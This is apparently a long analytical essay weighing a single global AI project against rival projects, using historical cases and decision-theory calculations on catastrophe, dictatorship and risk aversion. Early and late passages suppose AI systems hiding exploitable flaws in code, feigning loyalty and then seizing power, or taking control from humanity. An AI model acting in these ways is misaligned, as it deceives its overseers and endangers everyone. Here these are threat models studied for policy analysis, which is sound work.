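In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Computers without CrowdStrike's software kept working, and people could repair the crashed ones by hand. A single AI project might put one model into armies, power grids and laboratories everywhere, and every copy would share any hidden flaw in the model's goals.

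The flaw would also be harder to find without rival systems. For example, a model might leave weaknesses in the security software it writes so that it can exploit them later. A copy of that model might have the same reason to hide them, but another developer's model might point them out. Even if the other developer's model were no more trustworthy overall, it could help by disagreeing often enough to make people investigate.

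Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and the developer's own tests would miss it 20% of the time. The chance of releasing a model with an undetected flaw is then 1%. If an independent system catches half of what the tests miss, that chance falls to 0.5%. But a monopoly with more time might halve the chance of creating the flaw, which would also give 0.5%. So the loss of outside comparison has to be weighed against what the project does with the time it gains.

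A careful monopoly could make some comparisons itself by having two teams train separate models with different data and methods. It would have to pay for both teams, and they would still report to the same managers. A merged Western project could in theory compare its model with a Chinese one, but rivals on bad terms are unlikely to help each other find flaws.

A coup could make an alignment failure more dangerous. The plotters would have to give AI systems control of weapons and communications, and they couldn't recruit many people to supervise those systems without risking exposure. A misaligned AI that had only pretended to be loyal could then keep the power for itself. Human and AI takeovers are therefore hard to treat as alternatives, since an attempt at one may lead to the other.

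### Mistakes that no competitor corrects

In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who believed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Biologists in other countries carried on with genetics. When Lysenko lost his influence in the mid-1960s, Soviet scientists could learn from almost two decades of foreign research. If the whole world had adopted his theories, the mistake might have lasted longer and been harder to correct.

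A worldwide AI monopoly could make the same kind of mistake about safety. If its leaders chose the wrong method for aligning AI, no outside laboratory could show they were wrong by building a comparable system another way. Critics inside the project might see the mistake, but they would have to persuade the people who had chosen the method.

Those leaders might also hear only good news. In 1959 the Communist Party chief in the Ryazan region promised to triple meat deliveries within a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy and breeding cattle. Production then collapsed, and he killed himself in 1960. A manager in an AI project could similarly exaggerate the results of a safety test. Customers and rivals can sometimes expose a company's false claims by comparing its model with another.

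The same applies to less dramatic decisions, such as what an AI should refuse to do and whose interests it should favour. People who dislike one company's choices can switch to another, but under a monopoly they can only complain or do without. Competition won't correct every mistake, and racing between companies causes others.

### Why a dictatorship might never end

Dictatorships have ended in several ways. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after Franco died. Argentina's generals gave up power after losing the Falklands War. Strikes helped force Poland's Communist government to negotiate in 1989, and later that year the Romanian army abandoned Nicolae Ceaușescu.

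Advanced AI could make a ruler harder to remove. A ruler with AI workers can ignore strikes, and a ruler with AI soldiers doesn't have to worry that they will change sides. AI can watch everybody, so opponents may never get the chance to organise. A worldwide ruler also has no foreign enemy to lose a war against.

The regime might also outlast its leaders. In a 2022 essay on lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. Human successors reinterpret their predecessors' wishes, but an institution could store exact digital copies of an AI system with its goals and check later systems against the original. AI would make this possible but not automatic, because it would still require a dominant institution that wanted to preserve its goals.

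Some invented numbers show how complete this control would have to be. Suppose a dictator has a 2% yearly chance of dying without a successor who can hold on, a 3% chance of losing power to insiders, and a 1% chance each of falling to a revolt or a foreign enemy. The regime then has an even chance of lasting about ten years. If AI reduces the total risk to 0.1% a year, it has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. But if the one remaining weakness is a 1% yearly chance of losing power to insiders, that falls to about 69 years, so the regime can last a long time without being permanent.

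The strongest reason to doubt that a dictatorship would be permanent is that developers could train the AI it relies on to obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup. AI soldiers trained this way could disobey orders, as the KGB unit did in 1991. But a monopoly that controls all advanced training could train the next model not to refuse.

### The character of a sole ruler

In 2026 two writers on AI safety debated what one person would do with obedient superintelligent AI and no rivals. The optimist thinks secure power would improve most people who held it. On this view, past rulers did terrible things because they wanted wealth, feared being overthrown or believed bad advice. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, brutalised the Congolese for their rubber. A ruler with superintelligent AI would not need to exploit people for wealth or fear enemies, and would have excellent advice.

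The optimist thinks most people care about others at least a little, which might be enough when a ruler can be generous while giving up almost nothing. Most would also rather be remembered as heroes than as villains. Critics would still call the ruler a tyrant, and the ruler could ask the AI whether they had a point. A ruler who wanted flattery instead of an honest answer would have to ask for it, and so would know the praise was false.

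The pessimist draws a different lesson from Leopold. The same man treated Belgians much better than Congolese, over whom he had far more power. A ruler who needs nothing from people may have no reason to exploit them, but also none to keep them around. Not being needed for their labour didn't protect Native Americans in the early United States.

Even a generous ruler might impose a religion or ideology on everyone. The pessimist also doubts that rulers will want honest AI, since powerful people have often preferred advisers who agree with them. A ruler whose AI never objects could come to see other people as less important or even less real.

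A reader argues that comfort often makes people complacent. Moral progress tends to come from difficult experiences that people wouldn't choose, and a ruler with superintelligent AI could avoid all of them. The reader imagines giving this power to a three-year-old, who would never have to grow up. We wouldn't expect the child to become wise just because good advice was available.

The optimist replies mainly by pointing to time. A ruler might waste a century on yachts and still ask, in the end, how to be a better person. But the reader notes that the ruler might first make some other request that closes off the possibility, such as an alteration to the ruler's own mind. If the yearly chance of asking for honest moral guidance is g, and the yearly chance of making a bad and irreversible choice is b, then

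P(guidance comes first) ≈ g/(g + b).

With g at 2% and b at 1%, guidance comes before an irreversible bad choice about two thirds of the time. With g at 1% and b at 4%, it comes first a fifth of the time. Living for another ten thousand years barely changes either figure. The optimist therefore has to argue both that people improve when they are safe and that irreversible bad choices are rare.

Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has ever had this kind of power. The behavior of ordinary rich people is mixed evidence. Many give to charity, but rich countries leave plenty of suffering that they could relieve cheaply, and physical safety doesn't stop people from worrying about their status. The optimist accepts that there is a 1% to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome under the people most likely to gain control. Both debaters would prefer that nobody build obedient superintelligence.

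### Who is likely to end up in charge

Population averages matter less if the worst people are the most likely to win power. Suppose one person in 100 is malign, and each of five rounds of competition doubles the odds that the winner is malign. Those odds rise from 1:99 to 32:99, a 24% chance. The optimist's upper estimate of 10% allows for selection to multiply the original odds by about 11, which would take roughly three and a half rounds.

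Competition for power doesn't always favour bad people. Politicians and executives need supporters, and people who keep their promises find it easier to get them. But AI-enabled coups would weaken this advantage, since a plotter would need fewer supporters. A decent person might also refuse to seize power, even in a bloodless coup.

So it matters how the ruler got the job. A director whom several governments appoint and can dismiss has been selected very differently from someone who took over the project by secretly changing its AI. Even an appointed director could be a bad choice, and repeated competition for the post would restore some selection pressure. The optimist agrees that a small group would be safer than one person, because its members could restrain the worst among them. As the correlation formula showed, this works much less well if they are all alike.

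### Vetoes, deadlines and market access

A single project could leave sales to other companies, as in the proposal to limit it to pre-training. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it could also publish its risk analyses and accept limits on advertising and investing in the media. But competing companies sell their models to survive, whereas a monopoly would do so only because a policy required it. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it became enormously powerful, and they hadn't seen a convincing answer when they wrote the note in 2024.

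MacAskill's later plan offers a possible answer, because each of its nine founding governments could shut down the project's data centres. The project could quietly break a written rule, but it would have to disable a government's physical switch to get around it, and the other governments might notice in time to use their own.

If every government has its own switch, any of them could use it for blackmail. The table covers a hypothetical case in which one founder attempts a coup and each of the other eight independently has a 30% chance of being willing and able to use its switch. In this case, each of the nine also has a 2% yearly chance of trying to shut the project down for a bad reason.

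| Governments needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping the coup | Yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 17% |
| 2 | 74% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 45% | 0.06% |

On these numbers, requiring two governments looks like a sensible compromise if the governments act independently, but they might not. If there is a 40% chance that all the switches share a fault or that nobody sees the coup coming, even the one-government rule stops the coup only 57% of the time. A shutdown also does nothing about weapons the AI has already designed or copies running elsewhere.

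*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that powerful people or an AI system could capture central enforcement infrastructure and then disable it, bypass it or use it as a weapon. Shared limits on several developers carry this risk too, because an inspection agency that could switch off every data centre except its own would be well placed to create a monopoly.

Roman dictators traditionally served for no more than six months, and for centuries they gave up power on time. Sulla took the office without a time limit after winning a civil war, though he later resigned. Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Once one man commanded more loyal soldiers than the rest of the state could resist, the six-month limit held only if he chose to respect it.

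An AI project might reach that position before its deadline. Suppose its leaders value keeping power at 1, stepping down at 0.5 and a failed attempt to stay at 0. They will try to stay if their chance of success is above 50%. If that chance starts at 10% and rises by 15 percentage points a year, it will be 40% after two years and 85% after five, so a two-year deadline will probably hold and a five-year deadline probably won't. The five-year deadline in MacAskill's plan therefore protects against this only if the other founders are still strong enough to enforce it.

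Market access would make everyone else stronger, so it could help enforce a deadline. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. A tougher version would require it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model, a measure that counts improvements in algorithms as well as hardware. Buyers would be about a year behind if effective computing power grew tenfold each year, and only a month behind if it grew tenfold each month during an intelligence explosion, although a month could then make an enormous difference.

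Hadshar and Davidson proposed the weight sales for a market with several projects, where competing developers could build on what they bought. In a strict monopoly, buyers would need permission to do that. The choice between weights and accounts is also as awkward here as it was between states. Weights protect outsiders more because the project gives up control over them, but they can spread dangerous abilities. Accounts stay under the project's control, so it could close them all on the first day of a coup.

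### Agreements that protect dictators

International agreements could prevent a global dictatorship and still make several smaller ones permanent. In 2026 one critic of plans to develop AGI jointly with China worried that the plans might guarantee an autocracy a share of space forever, perhaps in proportion to its population. If people settled that share, a dictator or chosen successors might rule as many as 10⁵² future people. The number is extremely speculative, but the worry also applies on Earth, where a dictator with AI police and a binding promise that no other country will interfere would have little to fear.

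The critic acknowledged that such rulers might not use their resources harmfully and that refusing an agreement could be more dangerous. Even MacAskill's plan, which would have only democracies as founders, includes a promise to respect the sovereignty of countries outside it. Governments could instead offer some benefits only to countries that let people emigrate, or grant rights in space for a limited period. A dictator who expected to lose power under those terms would have less reason to sign, and more reason to attack while an attack could still succeed.

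## What a risk-averse chooser should pick once all the risks are counted

Nobody can yet say how likely rival AI powers are to ruin the world, or how likely a single project is to end up under a cruel ruler, so calculations with invented numbers can't settle the choice. They can still show which probabilities a cautious person most needs to know, and why two cautious people may disagree even if they accept the same probabilities.

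The values below run from 0 (extinction) to 1 (the best future humanity could achieve). At first, "broad control" means control spread over several rival projects, so it has both the benefits of averaging and the danger of a multipolar catastrophe. The comparison later adds a single project with many controllers.

### How broad control can have the wider spread

Let a future be worth 0 with probability c, because of a catastrophe, and otherwise have an average value of m and a variance of s². The overall average is (1 − c)m. The average of the squared value is (1 − c)(s² + m²), because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Subtracting the square of the overall average gives

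Var = (1 − c)s² + c(1 − c)m².

The s² term comes from not knowing how good a surviving future will be, and the m² term from not knowing whether there will be one. Sharing power among people with different values shrinks s², but it can't shrink the m² term, and it may raise c if it creates rival AI powers.

So broad control can produce a wider spread of outcomes than a single controller, even with perfect averaging (s = 0). If m is 0.5, broad control with perfect averaging and a 30% chance of catastrophe has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.0525. A single controller with the same m and a 5% chance of catastrophe has a variance of 0.95s² + 0.0119, which is lower if s is below about 0.21.

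A ruler who is equally likely to achieve 0.3 or 0.7 has an s of 0.2 and just meets this condition. A ruler who is equally likely to achieve 0.1 or 0.9 has an s of 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.164, about three times that of broad control. The usual claim about variance therefore holds only if potential rulers differ a good deal, which they may well do. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If that is right, it probably matters a great deal who gains power and which values they make permanent.

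Variance is still a poor measure of how cautious a choice is. The product c(1 − c) is the same for a 1% chance of catastrophe as for a 99% chance, so with s = 0 the variance is about 0.0025 in both cases. Once catastrophe is more likely than not, making it even more likely reduces the variance.

A better measure would count only the shortfall below some target. With a target of 0.5, the mean squared shortfall is 0.25c for broad control and 0.0885 for the ruler who achieves 0.1 or 0.9, so broad control does better if c, its risk of catastrophe, is below 35%. With a target of 0.1, that threshold falls to 5%, because only extinction counts as a shortfall.

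### One controller against rival projects

A lone controller whom nobody can remove is a tyrant by definition, but may govern well or badly. Suppose such a controller brings a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 47.5% chance of good rule worth 0.9 and a 47.5% chance of bad rule worth 0.1. Suppose also that broad control is worth 0.5 if there is no catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

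The average outcome is 0.475 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.475 under a lone controller and 0.5(1 − c) under broad control. Someone who maximises the average should therefore choose broad control only if c is below 5%. Rivalry must be less dangerous than the lone controller because spreading control does not itself raise the average.

Under Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p², the lone controller scores

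0.95² × 0.1 + 0.475² × 0.8 = 0.271.

With squared weights, a gamble is worth what you would get on average if you played it twice and had to keep the worse result. If you played the lone-controller gamble twice, both plays would avoid extinction about 90% of the time, but both would produce a good ruler only about 23% of the time. Broad control scores 0.5(1 − c)², which is higher than the lone controller's 0.271 as long as c is below about 26%. Equivalently, broad control scores higher if the chance of surviving the rivalry is more than about 77% of the chance of surviving under the lone controller.

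The other rules give very different limits.

| Rule | Lone controller's result | Broad control is better if its risk of catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.475 | below 5% |
| Expected utility, u(x) = √x | 0.601 | below 15% |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 0.271 | below 26% |
| Safety-first, floor 0.05 | 5% chance of falling below | below 5% |
| Safety-first, floor 0.3 | 52.5% chance of falling below | below 52.5% |
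| Safety-first, floor 0.6 | 52.5% chance of falling below | never low enough |
| Lowest variance | 0.164 | anything at all |
| Maximin | 0 | zero, otherwise a tie |

If rivalry carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a safety-first chooser who cares only about survival should prefer a single controller, while one who insists on a tolerable life should prefer broad control. One who insists on an outcome worth at least 0.6 should also prefer a single controller, because broad control never produces an outcome that good.

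Under the risk-weighted rule, greater caution helps broad control only up to a point. Replacing p² with other powers of p gives these limits:

| Power of p | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad control is better below | 5% | 20% | 26% | 30% | 28% | 19% | 12% |

A moderately cautious person has a reason to oppose a single controller, who might turn out to be a bad ruler. As caution becomes extreme, almost nothing except extinction matters to the chooser, so the limit falls back towards 5%.

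Most people are probably not that extreme. Buchak has suggested that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable (cited in Mogensen 2024, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*). That means r(0.5) = 1/6, which corresponds to a power of about 2.6 and a limit of 29% for broad control. If she is right, reasonable people who are cautious in this way can accept a risk of catastrophe from rivalry of between 5% and 29%, depending on how cautious they are.

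### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the highest risk of catastrophe that broad control could carry and still be the better choice.

| Assumption | Highest average | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 5% | 26% |
| A lone controller carries a 20% risk of catastrophe | 20% | 38% |
| One person in ten would rule badly | 5% | 9% |
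| Three people in four would rule badly | 5% | 33% |
| Broad control has only ten independent controllers | 5% | 21% |
| Broad control has only two like-minded blocs | 5% | 12% |
| Half of all people would rule badly, but a lone ruler does so three times in four | 43% | 48% |

Broad control delivers the average of everybody's values, so its value also changes in the rows where one person in ten or three people in four would rule badly. If only one person in ten would rule badly, averaging has little to protect against, so even a cautious chooser should accept at most a 9% risk from rivalry. Two blocs also offer little protection if the members of each bloc think alike.

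The last row has a much larger effect because the lone ruler in it is worse than the average person. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that the future could depend on the whims of whoever happened to want to be a dictator. If that desire makes bad rule more likely, even someone who maximises the average should accept a risk of up to 43% from rivalry. Careful selection of the ruler would have the opposite effect. If the lone ruler governed badly only one time in ten, and broad control was still worth 0.5, the ruler would be the better choice under both rules even if rivalry carried no risk.

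So people who disagree about a single project may gain more from arguing about how its controller would be chosen than from arguing about how risk-averse to be. In the original example, no power of p could raise the limit much above 30%, but a badly chosen controller raises it to 43% without any risk aversion.

### Whether bad rule is worse than extinction

So far, we have assumed that life under a bad ruler is better than extinction. Some people would disagree, especially if the ruler were cruel and permanent. In this table, broad control is still worth 0.5 unless there is a catastrophe.

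| Value of bad rule | Broad control is better below (highest average) | Broad control is better below (risk-weighted, r(p) = p²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | 10% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 26% |
| 0 | 14.5% | 36% |
| −0.1 | 24% | 49% |
| −0.5 | 62% | any risk, even certain extinction |

If a bad ruler would leave people reasonably comfortable, someone who maximises the average outcome should prefer the lone controller, whatever the risk from rivalry. If bad rule is instead half as bad as the best future is good, the squared weighting gives the lone controller a score of −0.16, which is lower than the 0 for certain extinction, even though the chance of a good ruler is almost even.

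The table assumes that other controllers would stop a bad one from making people's lives worse than extinction. If each controller could instead do as they liked with an equal tenth of the world, people living under a bad one would gain nothing from kinder rulers elsewhere, and the value of broad control would fall too. With bad rule at −0.5, broad control would be worth 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the limit for someone who maximises the average would return to 5%.

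Maximin is the decision rule most sensitive to this ranking. If a bad ruler is worse than extinction, maximin rejects the lone controller, however likely rivalry is to cause extinction. It would even choose certain extinction over a one-in-a-million chance of a bad ruler. But if extinction is the worst outcome and both options carry some risk of it, maximin ranks them equally. A common tie-breaker compares the next-worst outcomes, which would favour broad control here, again regardless of the probabilities.

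The choice also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and makes the future nearly worthless but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as people have done with giant pandas. A safety-first chooser whose floor was the survival of the species would count this as a success. A floor meant to protect what people value about the future has to be higher than species survival.

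Rival powers could also bring about something worse than extinction. To extort concessions from the others, a power might threaten to torture prisoners or vast numbers of digital minds, and might carry out the threat to show that it was serious. Forethought mentions that a power might threaten to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy the universe, but that threat risks only extinction.

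Suppose rivalry brings a 15% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of terrible conflict, worth −0.5, instead of a 20% chance of extinction. Its average falls from 0.40 to 0.375. If bad rule under a lone controller is worth −0.1, the lone controller's average is 0.38, so someone who maximises the average would switch to the lone controller. Someone using maximin would also switch, because the lone controller's worst outcome is now −0.1 and rivalry's is −0.5. The squared weighting would still favour rivalry, by 0.27 to 0.13.

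People who reject a single project because tyranny could be worse than death should therefore also ask whether wars between AI powers could be worse than death. Like a lone controller, rival leaders may be cruel, but they may also have a reason to threaten each other, which a lone controller lacks because it has no equal.

### When caution favours extinction

The result that certain extinction can rank above a lone controller comes from the risk-weighted rule itself. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, makes a similar argument against *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that the people in it live well. He considers a donor who can leave things as they are, fund a charity that makes extinction less likely, or fund one that works towards a painless end for humanity.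 He compares these options across four possible futures, measuring value in extraordinarily happy years of human life.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

In the miserable future, people suffer for a billion years, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. Either charity would change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other outcomes would change in proportion. Since the happy future is 100 times more likely than the miserable one, preventing extinction raises the expected value by about a billion happy years.

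A moderately risk-averse donor should instead fund the charity that wants humanity to end painlessly. With r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 0.00000003 and the miserable one about 0.00000015, so misery counts nearly five times as much as happiness even though it is 100 times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, and the extra misery outweighs the extra happiness.

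This requires only ordinary caution. Someone with this attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species about as much as seeing 35 for certain. The squared weighting is even more cautious, so someone who uses it to defend broad control is using a rule that, given Pettigrew's numbers, also recommends hastening extinction.

Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to follow this recommendation. He expects many readers to conclude that the longtermist's account of value or morality must be wrong, and says he doesn't know what to conclude himself. He finds that the ranking holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, but that it depends on the power and on how valuable the happy future is. At a power of 1.5, the ranking reverses if art, knowledge and similar goods make the happy future more than two or three times as valuable. At 1.6, it holds even if they make that future eight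 times as valuable.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that there may be better ways to avoid misery, such as working directly against permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the one that makes good futures more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever your attitude to risk. Similarly, someone who fears that a cruel ruler will seize a single project should look for safeguards against a seizure before accepting a dangerous race as the alternative.

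They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction painlessly. Humanity is unlikely to end voluntarily because so many people want children, and the other methods would involve war, severe climate change or dangerous AI, all of which could also make a miserable future more likely. This reply is strong when applied to the choice between AI powers, because a war between them might leave survivors under the winner's dictatorship. Someone who prefers extinction to tyranny therefore can't count on rivalry to avoid tyranny.

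Another response is to give up the risk-weighted rule, but that also means giving up the 26% limit it produced in the original example. Someone who maximised the average instead would accept only a 5% risk from rivalry. One could keep the rule and still favour humanity's survival by insisting that even the worst tyranny is better than extinction, but this is hard to believe about a billion years of misery.

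The rule has another odd consequence for people who want to keep options open. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, there is a 70% chance that Earth and a nearby planet both become utopias and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With squared weights, this gamble scores −2 on a single planet, so a chooser who could prevent it on both planets would do so.

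Humanity can die out now and leave the other planet to take the gamble, or it can wait. If it waits, it has an even chance of gaining the technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet too before it dies out. Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting scores worse, even though it gives humanity a chance to do what the rule recommends on both planets, because the new middling outcome takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. A risk-averse chooser therefore won't necessarily favour a pause or a temporary AI project just because it allows a better-informed choice later.

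### Whose attitude to risk should count

The person deciding how many AI projects there should be also takes risks for everybody else. Pettigrew compares this to leading a group of eight climbers who are roped together. A fall on the next stretch would badly injure them all. Three would rather turn back and five would go on, but the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and that anyone making a choice that might seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are somewhat risk-averse, he thinks even a bold chooser should probably act cautiously on their behalf.

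Buchak's own principle is stricter. If we don't know a person's attitude to risk, she thinks we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew objects that this would apply even if the chance that the person is that cautious were only one in a million.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the climbing example has a simpler explanation, which is that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is. Consent doesn't easily settle the question about AI, because few people have agreed to either a race between AI powers or a monopoly.

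Future people are even harder to consult, because today's choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who can have a child now, who is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, who is certain to have a merely satisfying one. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later child bold. The parent should have waited according to the earlier child's attitude to risk, and gambled according to the later child's. A world of rival AI powers and a world under one authority might likewise raise people with different attitudes to risk, and each population might disapprove of the gamble that produced it.

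A risk-averse chooser must also decide whether to apply caution to what each person faces and then add up the results, or to add up everyone's welfare and then apply caution to the total. The two methods can give different answers. Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk requires the first method.

This makes a big difference to the argument from variance. Suppose a lone ruler will give everybody a life worth 0.9 or everybody a life worth 0.1, with equal probability. In a divided world, half the rulers give their people lives worth 0.9 and half give lives worth 0.1, and nobody knows which they will get. The total is certain in the divided world, so with squared weights it scores 0.5 per person, while the lone ruler scores 0.3. But each individual faces the same even chance of 0.9 or 0.1 in both worlds, and so would score both at 0.3.

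Dividing the world among rulers therefore narrows the spread of outcomes for humanity as a whole without making any individual safer. Rules that all the rulers agree on could narrow the spread and also make individuals safer, if they guaranteed everyone an outcome close to 0.5. So someone who favours broad control out of respect for other people's caution should prefer shared laws and rights, or at least freedom to move, to a large number of separate rulers.

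Mogensen doubts that this kind of respect can guide choices about the distant future. People who will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe have no welfare in the outcomes where the catastrophe happens, so it makes no sense to ask how good the gamble is for them. On this view, a chooser may still be risk-averse about the long-run future, but can't justify that risk aversion by appealing to what future people would want.

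### Adding the danger of getting there and a project with many controllers

The comparison has so far left out the danger of setting up a monopoly and the possibility that a single project could have many controllers. Such a project could end the rivalry without making the outcome depend on one person's character, as long as nobody seized control of it.

In the following table, rivalry carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Any single project carries a 5% risk once it exists, plus a 10% transition risk, which could represent a 20% chance of war if half of such wars would do permanent damage. Many controllers together achieve 0.5, and anyone who seizes the project is equally likely to achieve 0.1 or 0.9.

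| Option | Average | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe or bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival projects, broad control | 0.40 | 0.32 | 20% | 20% |
| One project, one controller | 0.43 | 0.22 | 14.5% | 57% |
| One project, many controllers, no seizure | 0.43 | 0.37 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| One project, many controllers, 20% chance of seizure | 0.43 | 0.31 | 14.5% | 23% |

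If nobody can seize it, the project with many controllers is at least as good as every alternative in every column. Attitudes to risk don't affect how it compares with rivalry, because both lead to an outcome valued at either 0 or 0.5. The project is better if people are more likely to survive both the transition and the project's own failures than to survive the rivalry. With these numbers, this holds if the transition risk is below about 16%.

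With a 20% chance of seizure, the acceptable transition risk again depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. Someone who maximises the average could still accept a transition risk of almost 16%, because a ruler drawn at random is as good on average as the many controllers. With squared weights, the limit falls to 9%, so the project is slightly worse than rivalry in the table. With the same weights and a 50% chance of seizure, rivalry would be the better choice even if the transition were perfectly safe.

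Shared control may be harder to set up than a lone controller, because more governments have to agree, or easier, because fewer of them have reason to attack. Even if the transition to a lone controller were perfectly safe, a chooser using squared weights would prefer a shared project that had no chance of being seized, as long as the risk in the transition to it was below about 22%. Someone who maximises the average would accept no extra transition risk to get shared control, unless they expected the lone ruler to be worse than average.

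The table also assumes that every bid for a single project either succeeds or causes a catastrophe. Rivals might instead catch up or sabotage it, a danger that *Multipolar AI is Underrated* raises for an American bid. If T is the chance that the bid causes a catastrophe and f is the chance that it fails harmlessly and leaves the rivalry as it was, then someone who maximises the average should treat the transition risk as

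T/(1 − f).

With T at 10% and f at 40%, this is about 17%, just above the 16% limit. A harmless failure still counts against the bid, because people have risked a war and may gain nothing.

Common limits on several developers could also match the best version of the shared project in every column if they reduced the total risk of catastrophe from 20% to 14.5%, including any risk from setting them up. With several developers, no one could gain control of all advanced AI by seizing a single organisation, though the inspectors' own power would need limits.
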